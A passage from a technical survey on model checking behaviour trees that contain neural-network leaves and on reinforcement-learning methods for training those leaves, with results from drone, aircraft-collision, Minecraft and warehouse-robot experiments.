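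An invariant is the simplest kind of property. If the grid had obstacles, one invariant would be that the drone is never in an obstacle, and a counterexample would be a run that ends with the drone inside one. Properties about reaching a goal need a language for time. In computation tree logic (CTL), A means "on every run", E "on some run", G "at every moment" and F "now or at some later moment". This gives two properties that sound alike:

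- AG AF goal: at every moment, whatever happens next, the drone will eventually reach its goal ("always eventually").
- AG EF goal: at every moment, there is some continuation in which the drone reaches its goal ("always able to eventually").

The first property is false for the wandering drone, because it could alternate between north and south forever. The second is true, because the drone can choose the right directions from wherever it is. The other common language, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes one run at a time, so it can express the first property but not the second.

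"Always able to" rules out dead ends, such as a pit the drone can enter but not leave. It is a weak requirement for a trained skill, since even a drone that moves at random satisfies it. Once a network replaces the random choice in Move!, the only choices left in the model are the environment's, so "able to" means that the drone arrives under at least one sequence of those choices. Engineers usually want the first property, which has to hold however the environment behaves.

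In 2024, Serbinowska and colleagues modelled a drone with limited sight searching for a moving target on a grid where trees block its view. Using nuXmv, they confirmed that the drone always finds a target that can move every ten turns. For a target that can move every five turns, they found a run in which the target keeps circling a tree and stays out of sight forever. A simulation with a randomly moving target might never produce that run.

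### One transition per tick

The most direct way to translate a tree is to make each visit to a node a separate step. Two ticks of the wandering drone's tree then take 15 steps. BehaVerify reduces this to two with a method called fastforwarding.

The method works because a tick contains no loops. Each node runs at most once, in an order the tree fixes in advance, so a formula can give each node's status at the end of the tick. In a Sequence of B and C, for example, C runs exactly when the Sequence runs and B returns Success, and the status of the Sequence follows from the statuses of B and C. nuXmv evaluates these formulas together and does not have to store which node is active.

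Variables can change during a tick. At tick 4 of the delivery robot's run, *charging* is true when BatteryOK? reads it, but Recharge! makes it false before the tick ends. BehaVerify would give the variable two versions, one for the start of the tick and one for after Recharge!, and BatteryOK? would read the first. If the tick never reaches Recharge!, the two versions are equal. The second version adds no states to the search, since nuXmv can calculate it from other values. A new version can add states only when the update involves a free choice. Compilers have long used the same technique, called static single assignment.

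Serbinowska and colleagues had already compressed ticks in this way in 2022, but engineers then had to write the models of custom leaves by hand. The 2026 paper measures how much the compression contributes, by running both translations in the same tool on a tree of adjustable size. These are the times to check a CTL property, with a limit of five minutes:

| Nodes in the tree | One step per tick (s) | One step per node visit (s) |
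|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 135 | 0.06 | 4.62 |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 |
| 519 | 0.24 | over 300 |
| 2,055 | 2.24 | over 300 |

Checking an LTL property on the largest tree took 154 seconds with the compressed translation. The two translations gave the same verdict whenever both finished. At 263 nodes, the compressed model has about a thousand possible states. The other model also stores the active node and the status of every leaf, so its number of possible states has 69 digits.

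nuXmv may be unable to check some other trees with 2,055 nodes, because this benchmark has only a counter and a true-or-false variable on its blackboard. The number of states in the compressed model depends on the variables, not the nodes. A tree of just over 30 nodes, for a drone that moves in three dimensions, had more than 7 million reachable states, and nuXmv took 87 seconds to check that the drone stays below a maximum height.

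Compression also makes some properties harder to write. Suppose leaf B must not succeed until leaf C, further to the right, has succeeded. The obvious formula also accepts runs in which both first succeed in the same tick, even though B succeeded before C within that tick. Excluding these runs requires a stricter operator.

### Putting a network into the model

A neuro-symbolic behaviour tree is a stateful behaviour tree whose transition function depends on a neural network. nuXmv can check it like any other stateful behaviour tree, as long as the model represents the network. Serbinowska and colleagues compared two ways of representing the network in 2025.

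One approach is to run the network before model checking. BehaVerify feeds it every possible combination of inputs, records the outputs in a table, and gives nuXmv that table in place of the network.

The other approach is to reproduce the network's arithmetic inside nuXmv with fixed-point numbers, which store each weight as a whole number and fix how many of its digits come after the decimal point. With six digits, three of them after the point, 1.5 becomes 001500 and 0.32 becomes 000320. Their product is 480000, and dropping the last three digits gives 000480, which stands for 0.48. With four digits after the point, the same multiplication gives 48,000,000, which does not fit into six digits. BehaVerify uses binary digits and relies on the engineer to provide enough of them. Rounding could also change which of two close outputs the network chooses, in which case nuXmv would check a slightly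 different network from the one on the robot.

On a small grid, the group measured how long nuXmv took to show that a drone never enters an obstacle:

| Neurons in the network | Table (s) | Fixed-point, 100 bits (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 53.15 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 96.36 |
| 300 | 0.07 | 153.37 |

The fixed-point times grow with the network because nuXmv has to represent every neuron. Raising the precision from 100 to 140 bits made little difference. The table times stay the same because the table lists only inputs and outputs. A larger network takes longer to run when BehaVerify fills in the table, but it does not add rows.

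The number of rows depends on the inputs. A drone and a target on an n by n grid have n⁴ combinations of positions, which is 10,000 for a 10 by 10 grid and 160,000 for a 20 by 20 grid. Each further input multiplies the total by the number of values it can take, so adding the battery level as a whole percentage from 0 to 100 would turn the 10,000 rows into 1,010,000. A behaviour tree can keep the table smaller by dividing the work between nodes. In the delivery robot, the table for Navigate! can leave out the battery level because BatteryOK? checks it.

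### Two networks on a 10 by 10 grid

In the 2026 paper, Serbinowska and colleagues used the table method on a drone that flies to one randomly placed goal after another on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles. They trained two networks to replace A*. Each has a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and, like the network in the 2025 grid example, chooses one of the four directions or no move. One network got every training example right, and the other got 99.95% right.

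nuXmv checked an invariant, that the drone is never in an obstacle, and a liveness property, that at every moment either the goal lies inside an obstacle or the drone will eventually reach it.

| Training accuracy | Never in an obstacle | Always reaches its goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | True (0.87 s) | True (9.24 s) |
| 99.95% | True (0.95 s) | False (33.15 s) |

In the counterexample, the second network keeps choosing an action that makes no progress, so the drone stops short of its goal and stays there.

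If the training examples covered every pair of free squares, about 6,000 pairs, an accuracy of 99.95% would mean three wrong answers. The harm each one does depends on what happens next. Suppose the network sends the drone north when it should send it east. If its other answers are right, the drone loses a couple of moves and still arrives. But if the network wrongly answers "no move", the drone is in the same place at the next tick, so the network receives the same input and gives the same answer, and the drone stays there forever. A test of the network alone counts one error in both cases.

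An engineer could establish the obstacle property from the network alone, by checking for every free square and every goal that the chosen move does not lead into an obstacle. Arrival, however, depends on a sequence of moves, each of which determines the network's next input. The model checker can follow this sequence because its model also includes the tree and the drone's movement.

The verdicts are exact for these two sets of weights but, unlike Sprague and Ögren's safety proof, they do not carry over to a retrained network. The engineer has to build a new table and repeat the checks, which took about eleven seconds in total for the perfect network. A verdict of "false" also does not show how often the drone gets stuck, because one bad combination of position and goal is enough to produce it, however rarely that combination comes up.

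The task also does not require a neural network. A* already solves it, and a robot that stored the table of 10,000 answers could work without the network that produced them. The experiment demonstrates the method but does not show that it works on tasks that only a network can do.

### Larger grids and an aircraft model

The 2025 study also included a larger grid, on which the drone and its target had 6.25 million combinations of positions. nuXmv took 29.32 seconds, including 11.75 seconds to build the model, to show that the drone never enters an obstacle. The check that the drone always reaches its target had produced no result after an hour, when Serbinowska and colleagues stopped it. On the small grid, the table method had finished both checks in a fraction of a second. To verify an invariant such as obstacle avoidance, nuXmv only has to find all the reachable states. For arrival, it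 also has to rule out every endless run that avoids the target, and the computation this requires can grow much faster.

The same study applied the method to part of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises the remote pilot either to do nothing or to turn left or right, weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). Its advice came from a large lookup table, which other researchers had compressed into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Which network to use depends on the previous advice and on how soon the two aircraft will be at the same height. Serbinowska and colleagues assumed that both always fly at the same height, which left five networks. Their tree checks the previous advice and calls the matching network.

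They first checked the networks' advice within small ranges of whole-number inputs. One property was that if the previous advice was a weak right turn, the next would be too.

| Input combinations | Translation (s) | Building the model (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,524 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 109,989 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 12.2 |
| 456,775 | 38.3 | 115.3 | Stopped after 10 minutes |

The largest case has far fewer input combinations than the large grid, yet nuXmv could not finish it. The group suspects that the five networks are the cause, since each adds its own table and all five set the same variable. The five tables have only about 2.3 million rows in total, so the number of rows alone cannot explain the failure. The content of the tables probably matters too, because nuXmv stores them in a compressed form that works best on regular patterns. Such patterns are common on a grid, where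 the correct direction is often the same for neighbouring squares.

The group also built a closed-loop model, in which the advice changes the aircraft's headings and the new positions become the next inputs. nuXmv took 49 seconds to build this model and verify that the aircraft stay at least 200 feet apart. However, the model rounds positions heavily, lets the aircraft change heading instantly, and calls the networks and checks the distance only every six seconds. At 500 and 700 feet per second, roughly the speeds in the first set of checks, two aircraft flying straight at each other get 7,200 feet closer in that time, so the model could miss a collision between two checks. Serbinowska and colleagues call the model a proof of concept and write that it cannot be used to argue that ACAS Xu is correct. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) had already found,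 using finer time steps, that the aircraft can reach unsafe states. It worked backwards from those states and gave a second-by-second trace of how the aircraft get there.

### A fault in the hand-written part

A checker can also find faults that have nothing to do with learning. Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, presented a tree for a drone that surveys an area with a camera. None of its decisions about the battery involve a neural network. In slightly simplified form, the branch that makes them is:

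```
Sequence (with memory)
├── Fallback
│   ├── MeasureBattery!    (always returns Failure)
│   ├── NotCritical?
│   └── Land!
├── NotCritical?
└── Fallback
    ├── BatteryGood?
    └── FlyToCharger!
```

`MeasureBattery!` returns Failure so that the first Fallback always continues to `NotCritical?`. The drone lands if the battery is critical and flies to its charger if the battery is low but not critical.

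Suppose the battery is low. The first two children of the Sequence succeed, and FlyToCharger! returns Running. Because the Sequence has memory, it resumes at FlyToCharger! on the next tick and skips everything before it. If the battery becomes critical during the flight, the tick reaches neither the measurement nor Land!, and the drone keeps flying towards the charger when it should land at once.

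Ingrand's checker found the property "attempt_to_land_if_battery_Critical" true. But the formula requires a landing only if the battery is critical *and* the battery check has just finished. The check does not run during the flight to the charger, so the formula does not require a landing then, even if the battery is critical. An engineer who saw only the property's name and the verdict would have had no reason to examine the formula.

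Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the tree in BehaVerify and checked a stricter property, that the tick reaches `Land!` whenever the main branch runs and the battery is critical. nuXmv returned a counterexample. Their copy is not exact, because the two tools follow libraries with different kinds of Sequence, but the fault also follows from Ingrand's own description of a Sequence that resumes at the running child. They point out that Ingrand's tool could also have expressed the stricter property. They found the fault because their checks were quick enough for them to try more properties.

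Rewriting the tree to keep its state on the blackboard instead of in memory nodes reduced the number of reachable states by a factor of about 80 and cut the height check from 87 seconds to half a second. Avoiding memory nodes can therefore make a tree easier to check as well as to understand.

### Other checkers

Ingrand's tool, BT2Fiacre, has some abilities that BehaVerify lacks. It has a built-in notion of time, so it can check directly that one event follows another within a deadline. An engine can also run the checked model on the robot in place of the usual behaviour-tree software, so the engineer doesn't need a second version of the tree. But the tool is slow. Ingrand reports that a server with 256 GB of memory took 76 minutes to list the drone's 49 million states. The tool also handled a tree with 172 million states from Nav2, a widely used navigation system for robots.

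MoVe4BT can model truly parallel nodes and fixed-duration actions, but the properties it checks can refer only to node statuses, not variables. In the 2024 comparison, it could check trees of up to about 200 nodes, while BehaVerify could check trees of up to 20,000. ArcadeBT can check only safety properties, and its developers tested it on trees of up to 18 nodes. According to Serbinowska and colleagues, BehaVerify is the only behaviour tree checker that accepts neural networks in the leaves.

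The differences in speed are only a rough guide, because BehaVerify's developers ran most of these comparisons themselves and no two tools use the same input format or define the nodes in exactly the same way. For example, BT2Fiacre exceeded the developers' five-minute limit on the height check, but Ingrand had completed this check with it on his larger machine. More encouragingly, the tools' verdicts agree. BehaVerify, BT2Fiacre and a third tool, BT2BIP, all showed that a published tree for a Mars rover can leave the rover unprotected in a storm.

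Statistical model checking runs many random simulations of the model, rather than searching it exhaustively, and estimates how likely the property is to hold. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check a behaviour tree together with the rest of a robot's software, written for the common robotics framework ROS 2. The checks found problems in a program for a robot arm. They take less than a second on an ordinary computer, and their running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model. But random simulations can miss rare runs, such as the one in which the target circles the tree.

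### Assumptions in place of the network

No table can cover the images from a camera. The number of possible greyscale pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has nearly 10,000 digits. Continuous inputs, such as speed, have infinitely many values, and rounding them to whole numbers leaves the values in between unchecked. BehaVerify has modes that describe each layer of a network by formulas instead of using a table, but the 2026 paper gives no results for them. In 2025 the group wrote that its attempts to use real numbers had performed very poorly. Specialised programs for verifying neural networks can handle ranges of continuous inputs, but *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) states that they generally work only for networks of modest size and that realistic sensors are hard to model.

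Serbinowska and colleagues propose using a specialised program to prove a statement about the network, then giving nuXmv that statement in place of the network. This is a form of assume-guarantee verification, which is older than the use of neural networks in behaviour trees. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) writes the basic claim as a triple ⟨A, M, P⟩, meaning that component M has property P as long as the rest of the system satisfies assumption A. If M is the tree with its environment, and someone proves separately that the network satisfies A, the whole system has P.

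For the drone on the 10 by 10 grid, the assumption could be that on every free square, whatever the goal, the network never chooses a direction that leads into an obstacle. nuXmv would then check the tree with the learned leaf free to make any choice that the assumption allows. If the drone avoids obstacles under all these choices, it will do so with any network that satisfies the assumption. After retraining, the engineer would only have to check the new network against the assumption, much as in Biggar and colleagues' rule for replacing a leaf. A lookup table is an extreme case of this, with a separate guarantee for every input.

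It is difficult to find an assumption that is strong enough to verify the tree but weak enough for the network to satisfy. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) already identified this as the main challenge. The assumption about obstacles is too weak to prove arrival, because a network that always outputs "no move" satisfies it. Requiring every move to shorten the remaining route would be enough to prove arrival, but it would exclude a good network that occasionally takes a harmless detour. Serbinowska and colleagues describe the approach as future work and have not yet tried it on a behaviour tree.

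The assumption about the network is hard even to state when the inputs are camera images. A robot's tree might rely on a network to report a person whenever one stands within two metres, but nobody can write a formula over pixels that picks out exactly the images in which someone is that close. Another drawback, noted by Watson and colleagues, is that this kind of analysis does not measure how safe the system is if the network does not satisfy the assumption.

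One way to model check a system that contains a neural network is to measure the network's errors. For each true state of the system, researchers count how often the network gives each possible output on a set of recorded images. They put these frequencies into the model in place of the camera and the network, and a checker can then calculate the probability that the system reaches a bad state. One example is TaxiNet, a network from Boeing that helps to keep an aeroplane on the centre line while it taxis. It estimates the aeroplane's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A model based on an equal mixture of the two would assume about 73%, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones, so the researchers use separate frequencies for each condition.

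This works for networks of any size, and a learned Condition in a behaviour tree could be treated the same way, although their examples, the aeroplane and a model racing car, do not use behaviour trees. The resulting probability is only as good as the recorded images. The model also draws a new output at every step, independently of the last one. A robot stopped in front of a misleading scene may receive almost the same image at every tick and repeat its mistake, like the drone that never reached its goal. In the model, it would soon get the right answer and move on.

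## Experiments on training learned leaves inside a tree

A tree can shape how a network is trained, whereas model checking starts once the network is finished. The tree determines when a leaf gets control, what state the world is in then and when the leaf has finished. Engineers can also turn the tree's Conditions into rewards. The experiments below, all in simulation, measure how often trained leaves succeed, how much training they need and how often they undo something another part of the tree has achieved.

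### A leaf as a reinforcement-learning problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. It learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because the algorithm multiplies a reward that arrives n steps later by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1.

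To train Navigate! in the delivery robot, an engineer has to define its observations, actions, reward and episode boundaries. The observations are the camera images and the goal's position, and the actions are wheel speeds. The reward might be 1 for arriving and −0.001 for every tick on the way. A training episode starts wherever the robot is when the tick first reaches the leaf. It ends when AtGoal? succeeds, or when BatteryOK? fails and the Sequence stops ticking the leaf.

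The options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999, describes such skills in general terms. An option has a set of states in which it may start, a policy, and a stopping rule that gives the probability that it stops in each state. Its policy can call other options, so options can be nested like subtrees. Pereira and Engel (2015), in *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents*, proved that a behaviour tree made of the standard nodes is a special case of this framework. A Sequence, for example, is an option with a fixed policy of calling its children in order.

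Options take different amounts of time, and the learning rule has to allow for this. If option o starts in state s, runs for τ steps, collects reward r and ends in state s′, the estimate of its value changes as follows:

Q(s, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, o) + α [r + γ^τ max Q(s′, o′)]

The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate, and the maximum is over the options o′ available next.

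In Pereira and Engel's translation, every node may start in any state, because a node checks nothing before it runs. In practice, a leaf starts only in states where the results of the earlier nodes allow the tick to reach it. This set of states changes when the other leaves change, which causes most of the problems in the later experiments.

### Learning an action, and learning which action to take

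Pereira and Engel tested their design on a simulated agent that goes from room to room, rescuing victims and putting out fires. Half the rooms contain a victim and half contain a fire of one of three types. Each of three extinguishers works on only one type, and the agent has to find out which. The agent loses the room if it uses the wrong extinguisher.

The first version of the tree has one learned Action, which observes the type of fire and picks an extinguisher. It receives 10 points for a correct choice and loses 10 for a wrong one. Over 30 trials of 400 steps each, its accuracy rose well above chance. The agent also rescued victims, fought fires and changed rooms at the right moments 100% of the time, but this follows from the tree's design, because the learned leaf could not change the order of the branches. The learning problem was also small, with only nine combinations of fire and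 extinguisher.

In the second version, the agent also had to learn which of the three branches to run, based on whether the room contained a victim and whether it contained a fire. It chose correctly 97.4% of the time for rescues and 99.1% for the other two branches. Pereira and Engel attribute the errors to trial and error during learning. The first tree ruled out these errors because it already fixed the order of the branches.

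Dey and Child's QL-BT (2013) starts from an existing tree and learns only which action to choose. According to *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning* (Kartašev, Salér and Ögren, 2021), the algorithm treats the lowest Sequences in the tree as the available actions and estimates a Q-value for each. It then gives each Sequence a Condition that succeeds only when that Sequence has the highest value. The best value in each branch can also set the order of the branches above it. Other designs that Iovino and colleagues survey confine learning to Fallbacks that the designer has marked.

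In joint training, the leaves and the node that chooses among them learn at the same time, as in Pereira and Engel's second version and the mixed deep reinforcement learning tree that Li and colleagues proposed in 2021. Pereira and Engel argue from the theory of options that nested learners converge, meaning that their estimates settle. The resulting leaves may still work badly together, because each may be maximising a different reward. The choosing node can also stop selecting a leaf that performs badly at first, so that the leaf gets too little practice to improve.

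A goal-conditioned leaf takes its goal as an extra input, so one network can serve several places in a tree. In a maze, for example, the tree could give the same network one waypoint after another as its goal. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) mention in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* that their group earlier combined goal-conditioned training with a hand-built tree for maze navigation. Sharing a network saves training, but the network must then handle the start states and constraints of every place where the tree uses it. For example, if one network drives a robot to a shelf with an empty gripper and back with a box, it must avoid dropping the box on the return trip.

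### When a better leaf makes the next one worse

In *Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees*, Kartašev and Ögren (2023) studied a ball that has to push a box into a goal area without either leaving the platform. The tree has one Condition and two Actions. Move To runs while the ball is more than two and a half box widths from the box, and Push runs when it is closer.

Move To was first trained to reach the box as fast as possible and combined with a simple hand-written Push. As Move To improved, Push got worse, although its code never changed, because the ball was arriving too fast for the hand-written controller to handle. A test of Move To alone would have shown steady progress, but the combination ended up succeeding in only 39.59% of episodes.

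Their remedy uses the value function of the next leaf, which gives that leaf's expected total future reward from each state. When Move To hands over to Push, it receives Push's value for the current state instead of a fixed reward for arriving. A ball that arrives slowly on the correct side of the box therefore receives a higher reward than one that arrives fast on the wrong side.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, this makes the combination optimal for the whole task. Suppose a step takes the agent from state s in the first leaf's region to state s′ in the second's. The value of that step for the whole task is r + γv(s′), where r is the immediate reward and v(s′) is the best total reward from s′ onwards. If the first leaf's training ends at s′ with no further reward, it leaves out γv(s′). Adding this term to the final reward makes the best policy for the leaf also the best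 policy for that part of the whole task. With more than two leaves, the engineer trains the last one first and works backwards.

The proof requires that the best route through the task moves from one region to the next and never returns. This condition fails if the best route sometimes has the ball back away from the box by more than two and a half box widths and approach from another side.

The results below come from 10,000 random starting positions for each combination:

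| Move To | Push | Success rate | Mean steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for speed | Hand-written | 39.59% | 238 |
| Trained for speed | Learned | 95.20% | 248 |
| Trained with value function | Hand-written | 96.69% | 276 |
| Trained with value function | Learned | 99.86% | 204 |
| One network for the whole task | | 98.76% | 192 |

The largest gain came with the hand-written controller. The gain was smaller with the learned Push because it had trained alongside the fast Move To and had already adapted to at least some of its awkward arrivals.

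This method makes the tree less modular. The two versions of Push have different value functions, so Kartašev and Ögren had to train a separate Move To for each. If an engineer later replaces Push, the old Move To will still run, but it will deliver the ball in states that suited the old Push. Neither the diagram nor the interface shows this problem. When several leaves might come next, Kartašev and Ögren suggest averaging their value functions, weighting each by how likely that leaf is to come next. The resulting leaf is reusable but not ideal for any one successor.

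### Rewards for keeping earlier conditions

A leaf can also undo the work of leaves that ran before it. Sprague and Ögren ruled this out through assumptions about the controllers, whereas Kartašev and colleagues tried to train leaves to avoid it.

They worked with backward-chained trees, which an algorithm builds from a list of goals. It replaces each goal with a small Fallback that first checks whether the goal already holds and then tries actions that could achieve it. Each action needs certain preconditions, and the algorithm replaces those with further Fallbacks in the same way. For the goal of having food, one step gives this:

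```
Fallback
├── HasFood?
├── Sequence
│   ├── NearApple?
│   └── PickApple!
└── Sequence
    ├── HasSword?
    ├── NearCow?
    └── KillCow!
```

The algorithm would next replace NearCow? with a Fallback that contains ChaseCow!. In the complete tree, which plays a version of the video game Minecraft, the agent must also be safe from fire and hostile creatures before it looks for food.

While the agent chases the cow, three conditions must stay true: it is safe from fire, it is safe from hostile creatures, and it has a sword. If one of them fails, the tree interrupts the chase to restore it. Kartašev and colleagues call these *active constraint conditions*, meaning the conditions, apart from an action's own preconditions, that must hold for the tick to reach the action. They don't include everything the agent has achieved so far. For example, the agent needed materials and a crafting table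 to make the sword, but it can lose both once it has the sword.

An engineer can read these conditions off the tree and add them to the reward. In the experiments, a leaf received 1,000 points for achieving its aim and lost 0.1 for each step. Kartašev and colleagues compared this reward with three versions that also discouraged breaking an active constraint condition. The first subtracted 10 points for each step in which a condition was broken, the second ended the episode at the first violation, and the third ended the episode and subtracted 1,000 points. Ending the episode imitates the finished tree, where a violation takes control away from the leaf. The game continued, and the next episode began once the rest of the tree had restored the condition, so the leaf practised from realistic start states.

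The experiment used two learned leaves, one for fighting hostile creatures and one for chasing cows, each trained for 2 million steps. The full tree then ran 1,000 times in each of two scenarios. The agent started near a hostile creature in one and hungry in the other.

| Training | Near a hostile: episodes with a violation | Near a hostile: mean steps | Hungry: episodes with a violation | Hungry: mean steps |
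|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the leaf's own aim | 20.8% | 446 | 100% | 952 |
| Penalty of 10 per step | 5.6% | 422 | 18.6% | 303 |
| Episode ends | 3.4% | 437 | 1.1% | 184 |
| Episode ends, penalty of 1,000 | 2.9% | 460 | 0% | 176 |

In the first scenario, avoiding violations saved almost no time, because an agent that steps into a fire can step straight out again. In the second, the ordinary chase led the agent close to a hostile creature and into a long fight, and the agent spent 790 of its 952 steps with a condition broken. Kartašev and colleagues label these violations "safe from fire", but in their discussion they attribute them to the hostile creature, an explanation that fits the long delay much better.

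These rewards preserve more modularity than value functions do, because the list of conditions depends on the tree and not on the weights of neighbouring networks. They make violations rare but do not rule them out. With 1,000 episodes, even the zero in the last row is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. A rate of 2.9% would be high in a real fire, so the tree still needs its escape branch.

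### Removing the actions that undo progress

An action mask removes an action from the options, whereas a penalty only discourages it. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) uses masks to enforce the condition in Ögren and Sprague's convergence theorem, that a leaf may hand over only to a leaf further along or to the goal. Unlike the active constraint conditions, this method works for trees of any shape, as long as someone can specify which order of leaves counts as progress.

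It is not enough to block actions that break a condition immediately. In one of their test environments, a slope leads down into an unsafe area, and an agent on the slope slides whatever it does. The step onto the slope breaks no condition, but a violation is then inevitable. They therefore train an additional network, the feasibility estimator, to predict whether the agent can stay within the permitted states for good. With l(x) positive inside the permitted set, f the movement of the system and u an action, the quantity to estimate is

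V(x) = min[l(x), max V(f(x, u))],

where the maximum is over all actions. A state is therefore only as good as the worst moment on the best path that leads from it. On the slope every path goes through the unsafe area, so V is low there too. During training, the leaf may only choose actions that the estimator rates as feasible.

Their larger test is a simulated warehouse where a robot has to fetch items and keep clear of a forklift truck. The robot has 37 sensor values and 6,250 possible actions. They trained Move, Grasp and Place separately, combined them in a tree and ran 1,000 episodes in a new layout.

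| Training | Mask in use during the test | Success rate | Episodes with a dropped item | Episodes too close to the forklift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | No | 78% | 54.55% | 37.66% |
| Ordinary rewards | Yes | 44% | 0.20% | 34.37% |
| Penalties for violations | No | 83% | 13.77% | 43.46% |
| Penalties for violations | Yes | 82% | 1.10% | 27.27% |
| Mask throughout training | Yes | 93% | 0% | 19.30% |

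The fall from 78% to 44% matters to anyone who puts a finished network, such as a pretrained robot policy, behind a safety filter. Rietz and colleagues explain that Place, for example, might learn to finish its task by dropping the item from too high. Once the mask forbids that, the network has no other way to finish, and the robot runs out of time. A network trained without Özkahraman and Ögren's filter may likewise stop being useful once the filter is added.

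The mask also shortened training. Place needed about 22 million steps without the mask but 13 million with it, because it no longer had to explore actions that release the item too early. In the smaller environment with the slope, training converged after about 100,000 steps with the mask, compared with a million with penalties.

In that smaller environment, the leaf that drives to the goal never entered the unsafe area, even during training. But the estimator had learned from the training of another leaf, whose job is to leave that area. In the warehouse, the first estimator needed 5 million steps of data from the unmasked version of the robot. Someone has to collect examples of violations before the mask can prevent them, which is easy in simulation but may be unacceptable on a real machine.

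Even the best version came too close to the forklift in nearly a fifth of episodes. The forklift moves by rules the robot doesn't know, and a trained estimator can mispredict its path. A mask from an estimated V lowers the rate of violations, whereas one from an exact V would keep the system in the permitted set from any feasible state.

### A tree that trains one network

A tree can guide training without controlling the agent. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) train a single network for the whole task and use a tree to calculate the network's rewards and action masks. They call this tree a masking reward behaviour tree. Its leaves look like Conditions and Actions, but they output a reward and a list of permitted actions.

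One of the test tasks takes place in a grid of rooms. The agent has to open the door to a room, pick up a key, unlock another door and reach a goal. The tree is a Sequence with one subtree for each of these four subtasks:

```
Fallback
├── SubtaskComplete?
└── Sequence
    ├── GoToObject!    (succeeds near the object)
    └── UseObject!     (runs until the subtask is complete)
```

At every step the tree ticks through its leaves and adds up their rewards. The last leaf the tick reaches supplies the mask. As the agent approaches the first door, it may only turn or move forward. When it gets next to the door, it receives a reward, and the mask now allows only turning and operating the door. When the door opens, the agent receives another reward and the tick moves on to the key.

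If the agent later drops the key, the completion test for that subtask becomes false again. The tree gives a penalty, and the next tick stops at the key's subtree, so the mask changes back to the actions for reaching the key. The penalty also prevents the agent from collecting points indefinitely by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

A language model wrote the completion tests, the distance tests and the masks, and the solver Z3 checked them against a symbolic model of the environment. One check found that the test for an open door became false when the agent stood in the doorway and hid the door from view, so the agent would have lost points for walking through. These checks concern the reward over runs of limited length and do not prove anything about what the trained network will do.

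Potteiger and colleagues compared four ways of training on five groups of tasks, three in grid worlds and two with a simulated robot gripper. They repeated each training run with four random seeds, both with predictable dynamics and with a 5% chance of events such as dropping the key. Agents rewarded only for finishing the task almost never succeeded. Agents given a list of subtask rewards, each available once, did better on some tasks but almost always failed when the gripper had to take a block to one of two targets. Reward trees with and without masks both had success rates above 60% on that task, since they kept rewarding the agent for recovering after a failure. In the task with four subtasks, the tree with masks reached at least 80%, compared with at most 70% for the methods without masks.

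They also moved the policies for one grid task to AirSim, a realistic drone simulator, and ran each for 100 episodes. AirSim simulated only the drone's navigation, while the grid world still simulated picking up keys and opening doors.

| Training | Success, predictable dynamics | Success, random events |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing only | 0% | 0% |
| Subtask rewards paid once | 5% | 57% |
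| Reward tree without masks | 94% | 45% |
| Reward tree with masks | 97% | 94% |

The method with one-off rewards did far better with random events than without them, even though they made the task harder. This suggests that results depend heavily on luck in the training run, so the exact gaps between rows deserve little weight. Only the version with masks did well in both columns.

An engineer can add a subtask to such a tree by attaching one more subtree. In the main alternative, a reward machine (a state machine that outputs rewards), a new subtask also needs transitions back to all the earlier ones. For three subtasks, though, the comparable reward machine was smaller, with 13 states and 24 transitions, while the tree's leaves had 18 states and 36 transitions.

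Another complication is that the reward depends on what the agent has already achieved, which its current observation may not show. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) therefore conditions the policy on the current stage of the tree when training simulated network attackers. It reports that this can reduce the amount of training needed.

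### Trees against monolithic policies

All four of Potteiger and colleagues' methods train a monolithic policy, and most of the difference between success and failure came from the reward. This makes it harder to credit the tree structure when a tree of learned leaves outperforms a monolithic policy. If the tree has a reward for every subtask and the monolithic policy has a reward only for finishing, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the rewards. A fair test gives both the same observations, guidance and amount of training.

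| Study and task | Monolithic policy | Tree with learned leaves | Equal information | Equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kartašev and Ögren, pushing a box | 98.76% success, 192 steps | 99.86% success, 204 steps | Same observations, similar rewards | Not stated |
| Rietz and colleagues, route past an unsafe area | Drives through the area | Avoids the area, trained in about 100,000 steps | No, only the tree makes safety a constraint | Not stated |
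| Rietz and colleagues, warehouse | Did not converge | 93% success | No, each leaf had its own reward and practice environment | Computing budget not stated |

Box pushing is the closest to a fair comparison between the tree and a monolithic policy, and the two performed nearly equally well. The tree failed in 0.14% of episodes and the monolithic policy in 1.24%, but the monolithic policy took about 6% fewer steps when it succeeded. The tree also needed an extra round of training, because Move To could learn from Push's value function only once Push had one. Kartašev and Ögren say that a single policy can easily solve this task and that they chose it to illustrate the theory. They expect trees to be worthwhile in much larger systems, such as one with 13 Conditions and eight Actions.

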